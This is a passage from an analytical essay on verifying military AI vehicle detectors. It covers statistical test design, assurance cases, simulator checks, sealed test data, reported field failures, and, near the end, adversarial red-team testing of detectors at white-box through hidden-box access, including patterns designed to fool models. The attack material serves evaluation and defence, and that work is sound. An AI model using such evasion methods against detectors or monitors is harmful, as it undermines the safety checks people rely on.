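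The developers could raise the threshold score, but the detector would then miss more vehicles. They could also combine several video frames, as Hawkins and colleagues suggest for pedestrian detection. If the software draws a box only when at least three of five frames agree, and errors in each frame are independent, the false-flag rate falls from 5 per cent to about 0.12 per cent and recall rises to 99.9 per cent. But a shed that looks like a truck in one frame will probably look like one in the next, so the real gain will be smaller and the team has to measure it.

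The army may not need 90 per cent precision. At ten seconds each, an analyst could check 590 alerts in under 100 minutes, and the time may be worth spending if a missed tank could destroy a convoy. However, an analyst who finds that five alerts in six are false may start to dismiss the true ones. The precision target should be based on the mission and the analysts' workload.

The Department of Defense warns against using a combined score to make this choice. The F1 score, a commonly used average of precision and recall, weights the two equally. A detector with 95 per cent recall and 16 per cent precision gets the same F1 score as one with those figures reversed, even though the second would miss 84 of the 100 vehicles.

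The department also considers "detects targets as well as humans" a poor requirement, because it could mean the best person or the average one, at their peak or typical performance. A useful comparison specifies the people, the images and the type of error. Hawkins and colleagues give an example from eye medicine, in which a model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times and one specialist reviewing the same cases did so 20 times. They note that even in this example, human performance may vary too much for a single benchmark.

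Each target also needs a confidence level, because a mediocre detector can do well by luck on a small sample. At 95 per cent confidence, a detector below the target would pass no more than one time in 20. The confidence level helps determine how many trials the test needs.

### Specifying the data and the evidence

Hawkins and colleagues and the UK Ministry of Defence both want data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For the vehicle detector, relevant images come from the type of camera the drone carries, taken at the heights where it will fly. Complete data cover the dimensions of the design domain. Balance concerns the proportions of different kinds of cases in the data. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure. Men accounted for 93.6 per cent of its training data, although doctors would use it for women too.

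The ministry notes that developers may need to over-represent rare classes so that a model learns to recognise them. That is sensible for training, but a tester who measures precision on the same mixture will get a higher figure than the model would achieve in use. The tester needs footage with realistic proportions, or can measure the two error rates separately and use the base-rate formula to calculate precision.

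Accuracy mostly depends on the labels. In a study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model's errors fell by 30 per cent when its labels came from specialists who had resolved their disagreements rather than a majority vote of three specialists. Strict targets make labels even more important. If annotators overlook 10 camouflaged tanks and label them "other", a good detector will find nine or ten of them and the test will count those as false alerts, nearly using up the day's allowance of 10.6.

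Finally, each claim should specify how it will be verified, as the ministry recommends for all requirements. Arief and colleagues allow verification by test, analysis, inspection, demonstration or mathematical proof. Under their default policy, a requirement with inconclusive evidence does not pass. That is a good rule for any test report, but their tool's value to a defence programme is still unproven because they evaluated it mainly on its own code, with 36 requirements and 449 tests.

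The original sentence might then become the following claims. Most of the figures are invented, and every claim except the one about failing light applies inside the design domain.

| Claim | How the team shows it |
|---|---|
| Finds at least 95% of the listed vehicle types, with 95% confidence | Test on images that developers have not seen |
| Finds at least 80% of vehicles under nets | Field trial with an opposing force |
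| Flags no more than 0.11% of other objects | Test on continuous footage from ordinary days |
| Flags no more than 1% of buses | Test on a separate set of bus images |
| Stops marking within five seconds when the light falls below the limit | Demonstration flight at dusk |
| Analysts reject at least 90% of false marks | Operational test at normal workload |

### Averages and civilian products

The claim about nets is separate because an average can hide poor results in hard cases. Suppose that 90 of the 100 vehicles stand in the open and 10 are under nets. A detector that finds all 90 in the open but only five of those under nets has 95 per cent recall and meets the overall target. If the enemy then puts half of its vehicles under nets, recall falls to 75 per cent, although the detector has not changed.

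A civilian product can have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose the army buys software sold for counting lorries on motorways. The software may have an excellent record, but only with lorries whose drivers were not trying to hide. Military use adds nets, decoys, smoke, wrecks and perhaps a different camera angle. The UK Ministry of Defence requires the same confidence in bought-in AI as in AI made for the ministry, and it warns that teams may need extra assurance capabilities to make up for missing evidence. The simplest precaution is to write and test a claim for every condition that military use adds.

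The supplier may refuse to share its training data or earlier test results. The Department of Defense suggests that buyers could sometimes invite bids with different levels of access to them. The buyer can then compare the price of access with the cost of the extra testing it would save.

### Building an assurance case

Even if the detector passes every test in the table, somebody still has to explain why those results justify using it, which is the purpose of an assurance case. The case has a top-level claim, such as "this brigade's analysts can use the detector safely and effectively over farmland in daylight". Below that are narrower claims, then evidence such as test reports. It also includes an argument for why the evidence supports the narrower claims and why those together support the top one. Adler and Klaes add that each step depends on assumptions, which the case should state.

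One assumption for the detector is that about 1 per cent of objects are military vehicles. Suppose the brigade moves to a district with 10 military vehicles a day instead of 100. Even at a false-flag rate of 0.11 per cent, fewer than half of the alerts will be right. The test reports are all still accurate, but the argument no longer supports the claim. A reviewer who had only a list of passed tests could easily miss this.

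Traditional safety standards are more like checklists. They assign each function a level based on its risk and prescribe measures for each level. Adler and Klaes argue that this approach transfers badly to machine learning. The strictest level allows a safety function to fail once in 10,000 to 100,000 demands, which is far below the misclassification rates they give for learned models. The standards also don't specify how effective each software measure must be, so nobody can tell whether a new measure for AI is equivalent to an old one.

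### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS gives a team a procedure for building the part of the case that covers a machine-learning component. It has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** The team decides which of the whole system's safety requirements the model must meet, given the people and other components around it.
2. **Safety requirements.** The team turns these into measurable requirements for performance and for robustness, meaning performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data.
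3. **Data management.** The team writes data requirements, produces separate datasets for development, internal testing and verification, and logs its decisions.
4. **Model learning.** The developers train and test candidate models, choose one, and record their reasons.
5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers check every safety requirement, using data that the developers have not seen. The more critical the model, the more independent they should be.
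6. **Deployment.** The team installs the model in the real system, tests it in operational scenarios, and sets up monitoring for errors and broken assumptions.

At the end of each stage, the team fills in a template argument with its evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, and counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces. A failure can send the team back to an earlier stage. For example, if the vehicle detector fails verification in bright sunlight, the developers may need more sunlit images, or the army may need to narrow the design domain.

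The second stage requires the most judgement. One AMLAS example starts with a self-driving car that must identify pedestrians when it is 50 metres from a crossing. The technical requirements include locating features to within 5 pixels and identifying whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. These are much easier to test than the original requirement, but the accuracy figure does not distinguish missed pedestrians from false detections. Hawkins and colleagues warn against relying on a single measure, so a team should not use accuracy alone.

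AMLAS also takes the safety requirements for the whole system as given. If the hazard analysis omitted buses, even a flawless AMLAS case could omit them. AMLAS mainly covers safety, so the army needs other claims about usefulness. It was written for models that learn from examples and then stay fixed, which suits the vehicle detector. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error. An agent built on a language model would also need claims about whole sequences of actions.

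### The American framework

Kapusta and colleagues, who work for the Pentagon's AI office, the non-profit MITRE and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, present a framework that covers the whole system and its mission. Its top-level claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. A detector that never marks anything would not satisfy this claim, because it would not achieve its intended outcomes.

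The process has three phases. First, the developers prepare by describing the mission and the system, defining the claims, and deciding what evidence they need and how reviewers will accept it. They then establish assurance through repeated assessments and improvements until the relevant stakeholders accept the top-level claim. Once the system is in the field, they maintain assurance by monitoring the system and reassessing it at regular intervals, after major changes, and when they identify new risks.

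AMLAS is more specific about models and data and supplies template arguments. The American framework covers usefulness and life after fielding more fully, but it leaves the choice of risk and test methods to the programme and sets no minimum performance or maximum risk. It is a proposal in a research paper, not binding policy, and according to the paper, programmes need more detail before they can apply it. The two fit together fairly well, since an AMLAS case for the vehicle detector's model could form one branch of an American-style case for the whole system.

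### When two reviewers disagree

The main criticism of assurance cases is that two competent reviewers may reach different verdicts on the same one. Suppose the detector finds 80 per cent of vehicles under nets. One reviewer may accept this because the brigade has other means of reconnaissance, while another may reject it because those means are often unavailable. Adler and Klaes report that this problem came up when they discussed their proposal with industry, accident insurers and standards experts. A prescribed review process does not solve it if nobody has defined when to accept a case. They also cite research that found no plausible justification for relying on techniques that quantify confidence in an argument.

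Assurance cases are also expensive to review. Adler and Klaes concede that a checklist requires less reasoning and can be quicker and cheaper, and that very few people have a strong background in both safety and data science.

They reply that a checklist also depends on an argument, but leaves it unstated. The people who wrote a standard judged that certain measures would make a system safe enough, often with much simpler systems in mind. An assurance case makes such reasoning explicit, so the two reviewers can see that they disagree about how often other reconnaissance is available, and somebody can then look up the answer.

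Reviewers can also agree on criteria before they see any results. Adler and Klaes suggest that regulators could fix the top layers of the argument, so that every case must support the same main claims. Kapusta and colleagues require a programme to set its acceptance criteria and review procedure in advance, but they give this job to the system's developers, who have an interest in choosing criteria they can meet. The army should approve the criteria itself, ideally with advice from the independent assessor.

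Measurements taken in service can settle some of the remaining disagreements. Adler and Klaes recommend attaching indicators to claims and assumptions to check whether they hold after fielding. For the detector, one indicator could be the share of alerts that analysts reject each week. Missed vehicles are harder to count because usually nobody knows they were there, so the army would need to search a sample of the footage by hand.

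I think the reply succeeds against the checklist but does not fully answer the criticism. Explicit arguments and agreed criteria should reduce disagreement about facts, but two reviewers can agree on every fact and still differ on how many missed tanks are acceptable. The risk owner has to decide that.

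## Testing performance with enough trials on the right data

The army's main claim is that the vehicle detector finds at least 95 per cent of vehicles of the listed types, with 95 per cent confidence. Suppose a tester shows it 20 vehicles and it finds them all. A detector that misses one vehicle in ten would also find all 20 about 12 per cent of the time, so 20 vehicles are too few to support the claim.

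### How many trials a claim needs

Let p be the chance that the detector misses a vehicle. If the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances in the next, the chance of finding n vehicles in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants a detector that misses 5 per cent of vehicles to have no more than a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

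n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.05 the answer is 58.4, so the tester needs 59 vehicles and the detector must find them all. The same formula works for other claims.

| Claim | Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| Finds at least 80% of vehicles under nets | 20% | 14 |
| Finds at least 95% of the listed vehicle types | 5% | 59 |
| Flags no more than 1% of buses | 1% | 299 |
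| Flags no more than 0.1% of buses | 0.1% | 2,995 |

For low failure rates, n is close to 3/p, so a limit ten times stricter needs about ten times as many trials. An ordinary day of footage shows 20 buses, so 299 would take 15 days of footage and 2,995 would take 150.

Requiring a perfect score usually fails even a good detector. A detector with a true detection rate of 98 per cent has only a 30 per cent chance of finding 59 vehicles in a row. The tester can allow some misses but then needs more vehicles. With one miss allowed, the detector passes if it misses none or exactly one, so the tester needs the smallest n for which (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ is no more than 0.05. For p = 0.05, n is 93.

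| Misses allowed | Vehicles needed | Chance that a detector with 98% recall passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

All four plans protect the army equally well against a detector with 95 per cent recall or less. The larger plans make the army less likely to reject a detector that comfortably exceeds the target. A programme that can afford only 59 vehicles should expect to reject such detectors fairly often.

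The tester has to choose a plan before seeing any results. Suppose a tester starts with 59 vehicles and extends the test to 93 if there is one miss, hoping for no more. A detector with exactly 95 per cent recall would then pass about 7.5 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

A public demonstration may amount to a single trial. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a flight over a snowy Swedish test range in January 2026. A drone carrying AI from Scaleout Systems found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and dropped an explosive on it. A pilot stood by but did not intervene. The flight showed that the system can do this, but one success only rules out failure rates of 95 per cent or more, at 95 per cent confidence.

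*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) criticises the Pentagon's usual scale of technical maturity for a similar reason. A prototype can reach level 7 out of 9 by working in an operational environment but still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Browne and Bailey expect some AI systems to need thousands of simulated sorties or test cases.

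The formula gives the number of trials needed to support a claim, but the army still has to decide which claims are worth that much testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) says the right amount of testing depends on context, including urgency, risk and what users need. It expects users to compare an AI system with what they used before. Analysts who currently miss a third of the vehicles may welcome a detector that has only been shown to achieve 80 per cent recall.

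### Failure rates too low to test

Some failures are so serious that even one in 100,000 hours would be too many. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, use the same (1 − p)ⁿ model to calculate how much testing it would take to measure such low rates. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Running one copy until it failed would take an expected 1,141,550 years. Running 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and the estimate would still be poor because it would be based on a single failure.

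One of the shortcuts they examine is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the line. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 98 per cent after the first fix and less than 0.08 per cent after the sixth. The fitted line reaches the required rate after 23 fixes, but the program would have to run for an expected 340,000 years before the 23rd bug appeared.

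Testing faster than real time helps if the system receives few inputs. A system with one input a month, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need only 16 days. An aircraft's flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so testing them at the same speed would again take more than a million years. Somebody also has to check whether each output was correct, which for the vehicle detector usually means paying a person to look at the image.

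A third shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and combine their outputs by vote. This would work well if the versions failed independently, but Butler and Finelli conclude that no feasible experiment could justify that assumption at such low failure rates. Vehicle detectors trained on the same images would probably fail on the same cases, since none of them would have been trained on a tank in snow.

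Other specialists agree that testing has limits but disagree about how much those limits matter. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), who works at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantifying reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case. He adds that a team that merely follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. The two positions are compatible if the team states which failure rate it needs. Testing can verify the detector's claims, which involve failure rates between 0.1 and 20 per cent, but not a claim that an armed drone will release a weapon by mistake less than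 once in a billion hours.

Evidence from before the test can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose engineers have reviewed the detector's design and tested an earlier version. They judge that there is a 90 per cent chance that it misses one vehicle in 1,000, and a 10 per cent chance that it misses one in 20. A detector that misses one in 1,000 would find 59 vehicles in a row 94 per cent of the time, and one that misses one in 20 would do so about 5 per cent of the time. If the detector does find all 59, then by Bayes' rule, the chance that it misses one in 20 falls from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

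Much of that confidence comes from the engineers' starting judgement rather than from the 59 trials. If they had thought the two possibilities equally likely, the same test would have left about a 5 per cent chance that they had the worse detector. For a rate of one in a billion, nearly all of the confidence would have to come from judgement, because no affordable test would add much.

Earlier results also have to come from comparable conditions, and results for last year's model may not hold for this year's. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* (2024) discusses how the Pentagon could combine evidence from tests of differing realism. It cites work by Wach and colleagues that does this with Bayesian methods, so that a realistic field trial can count for more than a laboratory test.

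### Why video frames are not separate trials

A drone's camera can record 59 frames in about two seconds. If the detector finds the same tank in all of them, a supplier might claim 59 successes. But the angle, light and background barely change in two seconds, so a detector that finds the tank in one frame will probably find it in the next.

Statisticians measure this with the within-flight correlation, ρ. It is 0 if results from the same flight are no more alike than results from different flights, and 1 if all the frames in a flight succeed or fail together. With n frames in total and m frames per flight, the number of independent trials that the data are worth is roughly:

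n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the tester has 1,000 frames from 20 flights, with 50 per flight, and ρ is 0.5. The denominator is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 frames are equivalent to about 39 independent trials, fewer than the 59 that the army's main claim requires.

More frames from the same flights add almost no information. Doubling them to 2,000 gives the equivalent of about 40 independent trials, whereas spreading the original 1,000 over 40 flights gives about 77. At this correlation, the 299 trials needed for the bus claim would take about 153 flights of 50 frames each.

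The tester has to estimate ρ from the pattern of successes and failures, which is impossible if the detector never fails. In that case, the cautious choice is to count each flight as one trial. Twenty flights without a miss would then show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the detector misses something on no more than about 14 per cent of flights.

Flights can also resemble each other. If the army parks the same 12 tanks in the same field for every flight, the tester learns mainly about those tanks in that field. Similarly, the 20 buses a day may be four buses that each make five trips. A good test report therefore gives the number of flights, days, sites and individual vehicles as well as the number of images.

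### Choosing the conditions

The trials also have to cover the design domain, which usually has too many combinations to test. One way to choose is to make sure that every pair of settings appears together at least once. For example, light, concealment and background with two settings each make eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

| Test | Light | Concealment | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
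| 1 | Day | None | Field |
| 2 | Day | Net | Edge of a wood |
| 3 | Dusk | None | Edge of a wood |
| 4 | Dusk | Net | Field |

The saving grows with the number of factors. Suppose the team adds vehicle type, season, weather, camera height, camera angle, vehicle movement and smoke, and gives each of the ten factors three settings. Testing every combination once would now take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 tests. But ten factors form only 45 pairs, and each pair can be set in nine ways, which gives 405 pairs of settings. Each test covers 45 of them, and a well-designed set of about 15 tests can cover all 405.

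This method can miss combinations of three conditions, or triples. In the four-test table, any two of dusk, nets and the edge of a wood appear together in some test, but no test has all three, and an enemy would probably choose that combination. The ten-factor case has 3,240 possible triples. Fifteen tests can include at most 1,800 of them, so at least 1,440 are never tested. If the hazard analysis identifies a triple as dangerous, the tester should add it by hand.

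Covering every pair also doesn't measure how often the detector fails. Fifteen tests are far fewer than 59, and each pair may appear only once. Rare conditions appear in the tests about as often as common ones, so the average result doesn't predict performance on an ordinary day. The method doesn't test factors that nobody listed. A sensible plan is to use the small set to look for weak spots, then run repeated trials on the conditions that matter most.

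Conventional software testers also measure coverage by how much of the code their tests have run. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* considers this inadequate for machine learning. The vehicle detector illustrates the problem, because it performs the same multiplications on almost any image. Proposed alternatives include DeepXplore, which searches for inputs that activate different parts of a neural network, and DeepTest, which alters the brightness, contrast or rotation of real images to create harder ones. These tools can find faults cheaply, but a picture taken at noon and then darkened still has noon shadows, so it can't replace a flight at dusk.

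### Checking a simulator before trusting it

A programme that cannot afford 153 flights may want to run most of them in a simulator. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Project Zeus* describes an attempt to combine live and simulated testing at Radnor Range in Wales in October 2023. Ten small and medium-sized companies built a synthetic version of the range and connected it to the ministry's own simulation software. Over three days, they showed Dstl how a test bed could evaluate uncrewed systems under the effects of satellite navigation, weather and terrain, with live trials to validate the simulated evidence.

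The UK Ministry of Defence reports that the companies connected the models quickly and increased the sensing range of some of the equipment. It does not report how far the simulator's predictions differed from the live results, which a tester would need to know before relying on the simulator. In a contract notice for a live demonstration of this kind, Dstl had asked for the issues and costs of the approach as well as its benefits.

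The figure matters because extra simulated trials do not remove a simulator's error. If the simulated nets are slightly too easy to see through, and this raises the detector's recall by five percentage points, a million simulated flights would give a very precise estimate that is still about five points too high.

To find such errors, the team can pick conditions from across the design domain, including its edges, and record the simulator's prediction for each before flying. It then flies in the same conditions and checks whether each result matches its prediction within a tolerance set in advance. Comparing only the averages is risky, because a simulator that is too easy at noon and too hard at dusk can get the average right. The team should also check whether the detector misses the same kinds of vehicle in the simulator and in flight.

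This comparison also needs a fair number of live trials. If the simulator predicts 95 per cent recall and the detector finds 51 of 60 real vehicles, the simulator is almost certainly wrong, since a result that bad would happen less than 1 per cent of the time if the true recall were 95 per cent. If the detector finds 55 of the 60, the result is consistent with a true recall of 95 per cent but also with 85 per cent. A team with so few live trials can still use the simulator to look for weak spots and decide where to fly, but it shouldn't count simulated successes towards the 59.

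### Keeping the test data sealed

The sample sizes above assume that the developers haven't tuned the detector to the test. Suppose they submit 20 versions, each with recall of just under 95 per cent, and a version passes if it detects all 59 vehicles in a test. Each version has about a 5 per cent chance of passing. If the results are independent, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one passes. If the developers can also see which vehicles each version missed, they can add similar pictures to the training data and pass without improving the detector in other conditions.

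British and American rules both require separate test data for this reason. Splitting a pool of video frames at random does not keep the data separate, because neighbouring frames of the same tank will end up in both the training and test sets. The verification team should collect its own images, on different flights, at different sites and of different vehicles.

The developers should then hand over a finished version. The verification team records a digital fingerprint of the file, which is a short code that changes if anybody alters the file. The team then runs the agreed trials once and returns a score for each claim. If it later releases individual images to explain a failure, those images become development data, and the team has to collect replacements.

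Public datasets cannot provide this protection. *Towards Multi-Fidelity Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Systems* describes VEDAI, a set of aerial images built for detecting small vehicles. VEDAI is useful for comparing methods, but a supplier may have trained its system on those images, so a high score would be weak evidence for the army.

Separation can leave developers without useful data. The same article notes that the Pentagon may hold sensitive mission data that would improve a model but can't be shared, while companies hold data the Pentagon can't see. Developers may therefore discover late, and expensively, that their model fails in conditions the government's testers already knew about. One way round this is to collect two batches of data under each difficult condition, give one to the developers early and seal the other for testing.

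The verification team also needs to know the right answers. In a field trial, it can check the system's output against a list of where the army parked its tanks, so it does not have to rely on labels.

### Distribution shift and the Air Force's targeting model

Sealed data can still be the wrong data, because the detector may face a distribution shift that the test didn't include. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes a well-known American example from 2021, an experimental target-recognition program that Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, discussed in a talk. Slashdot summarised the story that December in *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding*. Testers first gave the program data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle,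 then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although it estimated its own accuracy at 90 per cent.

The 90 per cent figure was the program's own confidence, not an earlier test score, so it is wrong to describe this as a fall in accuracy from 90 per cent to 25 per cent, as people sometimes do. Simpson also gave no sample size. If the program was right on two of eight attempts, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 65 per cent. If it was right on 200 of 800, the range would be 22 to 28 per cent.

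The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles also changed between the two sets of data, so we can't tell from the published account which of them caused the failure. Testing these three factors in the pattern of the four-test table above would have given a first indication. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator cited by Defense One, explains that models become brittle when too much of their training data comes from one sensor or viewpoint. Armies find this hard to fix because they have few pictures of enemy missiles from other angles. Some developers generate artificial images to fill the gap, which raises the same questions about realism as using a simulator.

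The program's high confidence scores on wrong outputs are arguably the more serious fault, because low scores could have warned the analyst to check those outputs. A tester can look for this fault by grouping outputs by confidence score and measuring the share that are right in each group. If users will read the score as a probability, around 90 per cent of the boxes that the vehicle detector scores at about 0.9 should be right. The tester has to repeat the check on data from outside the training conditions, because a model can pass it on familiar images and fail it on new ones.

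Developers can also limit the conditions in which they claim success. Air Force Times quotes a Ukrainian weapon maker, Matviyuk, who considers autonomous targeting effective in large offensive operations "where targets are not camouflaged". A buyer could write that limit into a design domain, then estimate how often an enemy is likely to leave its targets uncamouflaged.

### Failures in trials and exercises in 2025 and 2026

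More recent failures have often come from the parts around the AI model or the connections between them. In July 2025, the US Navy was testing drone boats off California when one stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, another boat ran into the stalled boat's side, went over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report. The two boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before the impact.

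Weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support boat and throwing the captain, who was rescued, into the water. One unnamed source told Reuters that both incidents involved software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and third-party autonomy software. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, then paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. L3Harris said it stands behind its product.

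In April, the Navy's programme office had publicised a successful demonstration of the software that controlled BlackSea's boats, calling it a major step forward. But a demonstration with one working boat does not test how the software handles a stalled boat ahead or a boat under tow, and neither situation is unusual. If the source is right about the cause, testing each company's product separately could also have missed the fault, because it arose from how the products interacted.

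Another exercise, in May 2025, used boats running Lattice, autonomy software from Anduril. More than a dozen boats automatically idled because they had not followed their instructions, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Crews were still towing them to shore at 9 a.m. the next day. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post that quotes the Wall Street Journal, adds that four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration. The Navy said personnel had handled the exercise safely.

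Whether the idling counts as a failure depends on the claim being tested. A boat that stops when something goes wrong may meet a safety requirement while failing its mission. But the July collision involved a boat that had stopped, so the safety claim also needs testing with other boats nearby.

Anduril's aircraft have also had problems. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes an Altius drone that fell out of control from 2.4 kilometres at a Florida air base, a second Altius that crashed after a spiral descent, and a Ghost X helicopter drone that fell during training in Germany. The company's spokesperson told Reuters that these were "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests, and that test failures were a natural and intentional part of improving its products. She added that the Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours.

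The first part of that reply is reasonable, since developmental testing is meant to find faults and a company that never fails may be testing too gently. But hundreds of tests across several products do not give a failure rate for any one of them. Even if the Altius had flown 2,000 hours without a crash, that would only show, at 95 per cent confidence, a rate below one crash in about 670 hours, and only for the conditions it flew in. The hours also include demonstrations and deployments, where conditions may have differed a great deal.

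A drone with a good flying record may still be of little use in war if its signals are jammed. Ukrainian personnel found that Anduril's Ghost drone struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation, according to The Daily Upside. Defense News' *Jammed and confused* (2025) reports on a four-day test in Alaska in June 2025, in which the Defense Innovation Unit examined whether small long-range attack drones could find, follow and hit targets while their navigation and communication signals were under attack. Only two of the four companies with contracts took part, because the other two were Ukrainian firms flying their drones in the war at home. A four-day test with two suppliers can expose serious weaknesses, but it is too small to establish a low failure rate.

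Heat and power problems caused much of the trouble at Project Convergence, a US Army exercise in California's Mojave Desert in July 2026. Kommersant's *Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026), a Russian newspaper report relaying American coverage, says 9,700 US troops took part over ten days. At about 40°C, servers overheated and batteries failed. Soldiers draped T-shirts soaked in iced water over the equipment, without much success. Wind carried drones away, and mountains cut their radio links.

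Minval Politika's *Стало известно о провале армии США в тестировании военных технологий с ИИ*, a fuller summary of the Wall Street Journal's account, adds that soldiers used no more than half of the drones' maximum flight time, to save the batteries and avoid losing aircraft. The AI tools did considerably speed up the analysis of intelligence and the choice of targets. They might have done well in a test on stored images, but such a test would not have revealed that their servers could overheat. US forces have fought several wars in similar temperatures, so heat belongs on the list of factors for any system they buy.

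The Army has also been developing target-recognition software for drones, using images from a range of environments so it can find hidden or camouflaged targets. ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones* reports that the Army will hold a live flight test at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Yuma is also in a desert, so the Army would need to test elsewhere to find out how well the software works in forest or snow.

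## Attack tests, mathematical proof and run-time limits

Random trials estimate how often a system fails in the conditions that the tester samples. An enemy instead looks for the conditions in which the system fails. Also, no practical number of trials can support a claim that an event never happens.

Suppose the army adds a learned program that steers the drone, alongside the vehicle detector. Checking the new claims might require three other methods. The figures in these claims are illustrative.

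| Claim | Method | When the method suits |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 60% of vehicles when the enemy can spend two hours and £200 disguising each one | Attack test | An enemy can influence the input |
| An altimeter error of up to one metre never changes the steering command by more than two degrees | Mathematical proof | The model is small and the claim fits in a formula |
| The drone never descends to less than 10 metres above the mapped ground | Run-time assurance | Sensors can measure the limit, and a safe fallback exists |

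### Attack tests

Good average results are a poor guide to how a detector will perform against an enemy who picks the worst input. As a simplified example, suppose a detector's score is the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by either 0.001 or −0.001. If random noise moves every pixel up or down by one unit, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by about 0.1. If an attacker chooses the direction of each change so that none cancel, the score moves by 10, which is 100 times as much, even though each pixel has changed by the same amount as before. Real detectors are more complicated, but they can have the same weakness, and a test with random noise would probably miss it.

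The key measure is recall under attack, the share of vehicles that the detector finds whatever the attacker does within agreed limits. Attack tests can only give an upper bound on it. If a red team, a group that plays the enemy, hides 30 of 100 vehicles, recall under attack is at most 70 per cent for those vehicles, and a more skilful team might hide 50. A red team that finds no successful attack has therefore not shown that the detector is secure, and it should report how hard it tried.

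The first limit to agree on is what the attackers know. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, plans to compare four levels of access, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), which answers bidders' questions about a programme to build a model red team. For the vehicle detector, the levels might work roughly as follows.

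| Access | What the red team has | The enemy it represents |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's code and parameters | One that has captured a drone and extracted the model |
| Grey-box | Some details, such as the type of model | One with a source at the supplier |
| Black-box | The ability to submit images and see the results | One that has bought the same commercial product |
| Hidden-box | No access to the model or its results | One that has only seen the drone fly over |

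White-box tests are a sensible start because they find weaknesses quickly. Tests at the other levels show which of those weaknesses a less informed enemy could use. But a programme shouldn't dismiss a white-box result just because the model is secret today. Drones get shot down, and the enemy can recover them.

The second limit is on the attackers' resources, including money, time, computing power and physical access. In the army's claim, the enemy has two hours and £200 for each vehicle, so a disguise that takes a workshop three days would not count against the detector. DARPA sets no limit on computing power in advance, but measures how much the red team uses and counts it in the team's score.

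Attack tests also need a control. Suppose the detector finds 90 of 100 bare vehicles, 70 when each is covered with a plain sheet, and 45 when the sheet carries a pattern designed to fool the model. The detector now misses half the vehicles it found before, but 20 of those 45 losses come from covering the vehicle and only 25 from the pattern. The army might reduce the losses from covering by using a different sensor, and those from the pattern by retraining the model.

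#### SABER

Most published attacks took place in laboratories. DARPA notes in its call for bids, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), that researchers usually controlled the input precisely and could read the model's parameters. Their results therefore give an upper bound on what such attacks can do, and nobody knows how close an enemy could come to that bound in the field. A pattern that works on a screen also has to work when it is printed and seen in glare and rain, at an angle, by a moving camera. DARPA says elsewhere that the operational security risks of AI on the battlefield ["remain largely unknown"](#) as a result.

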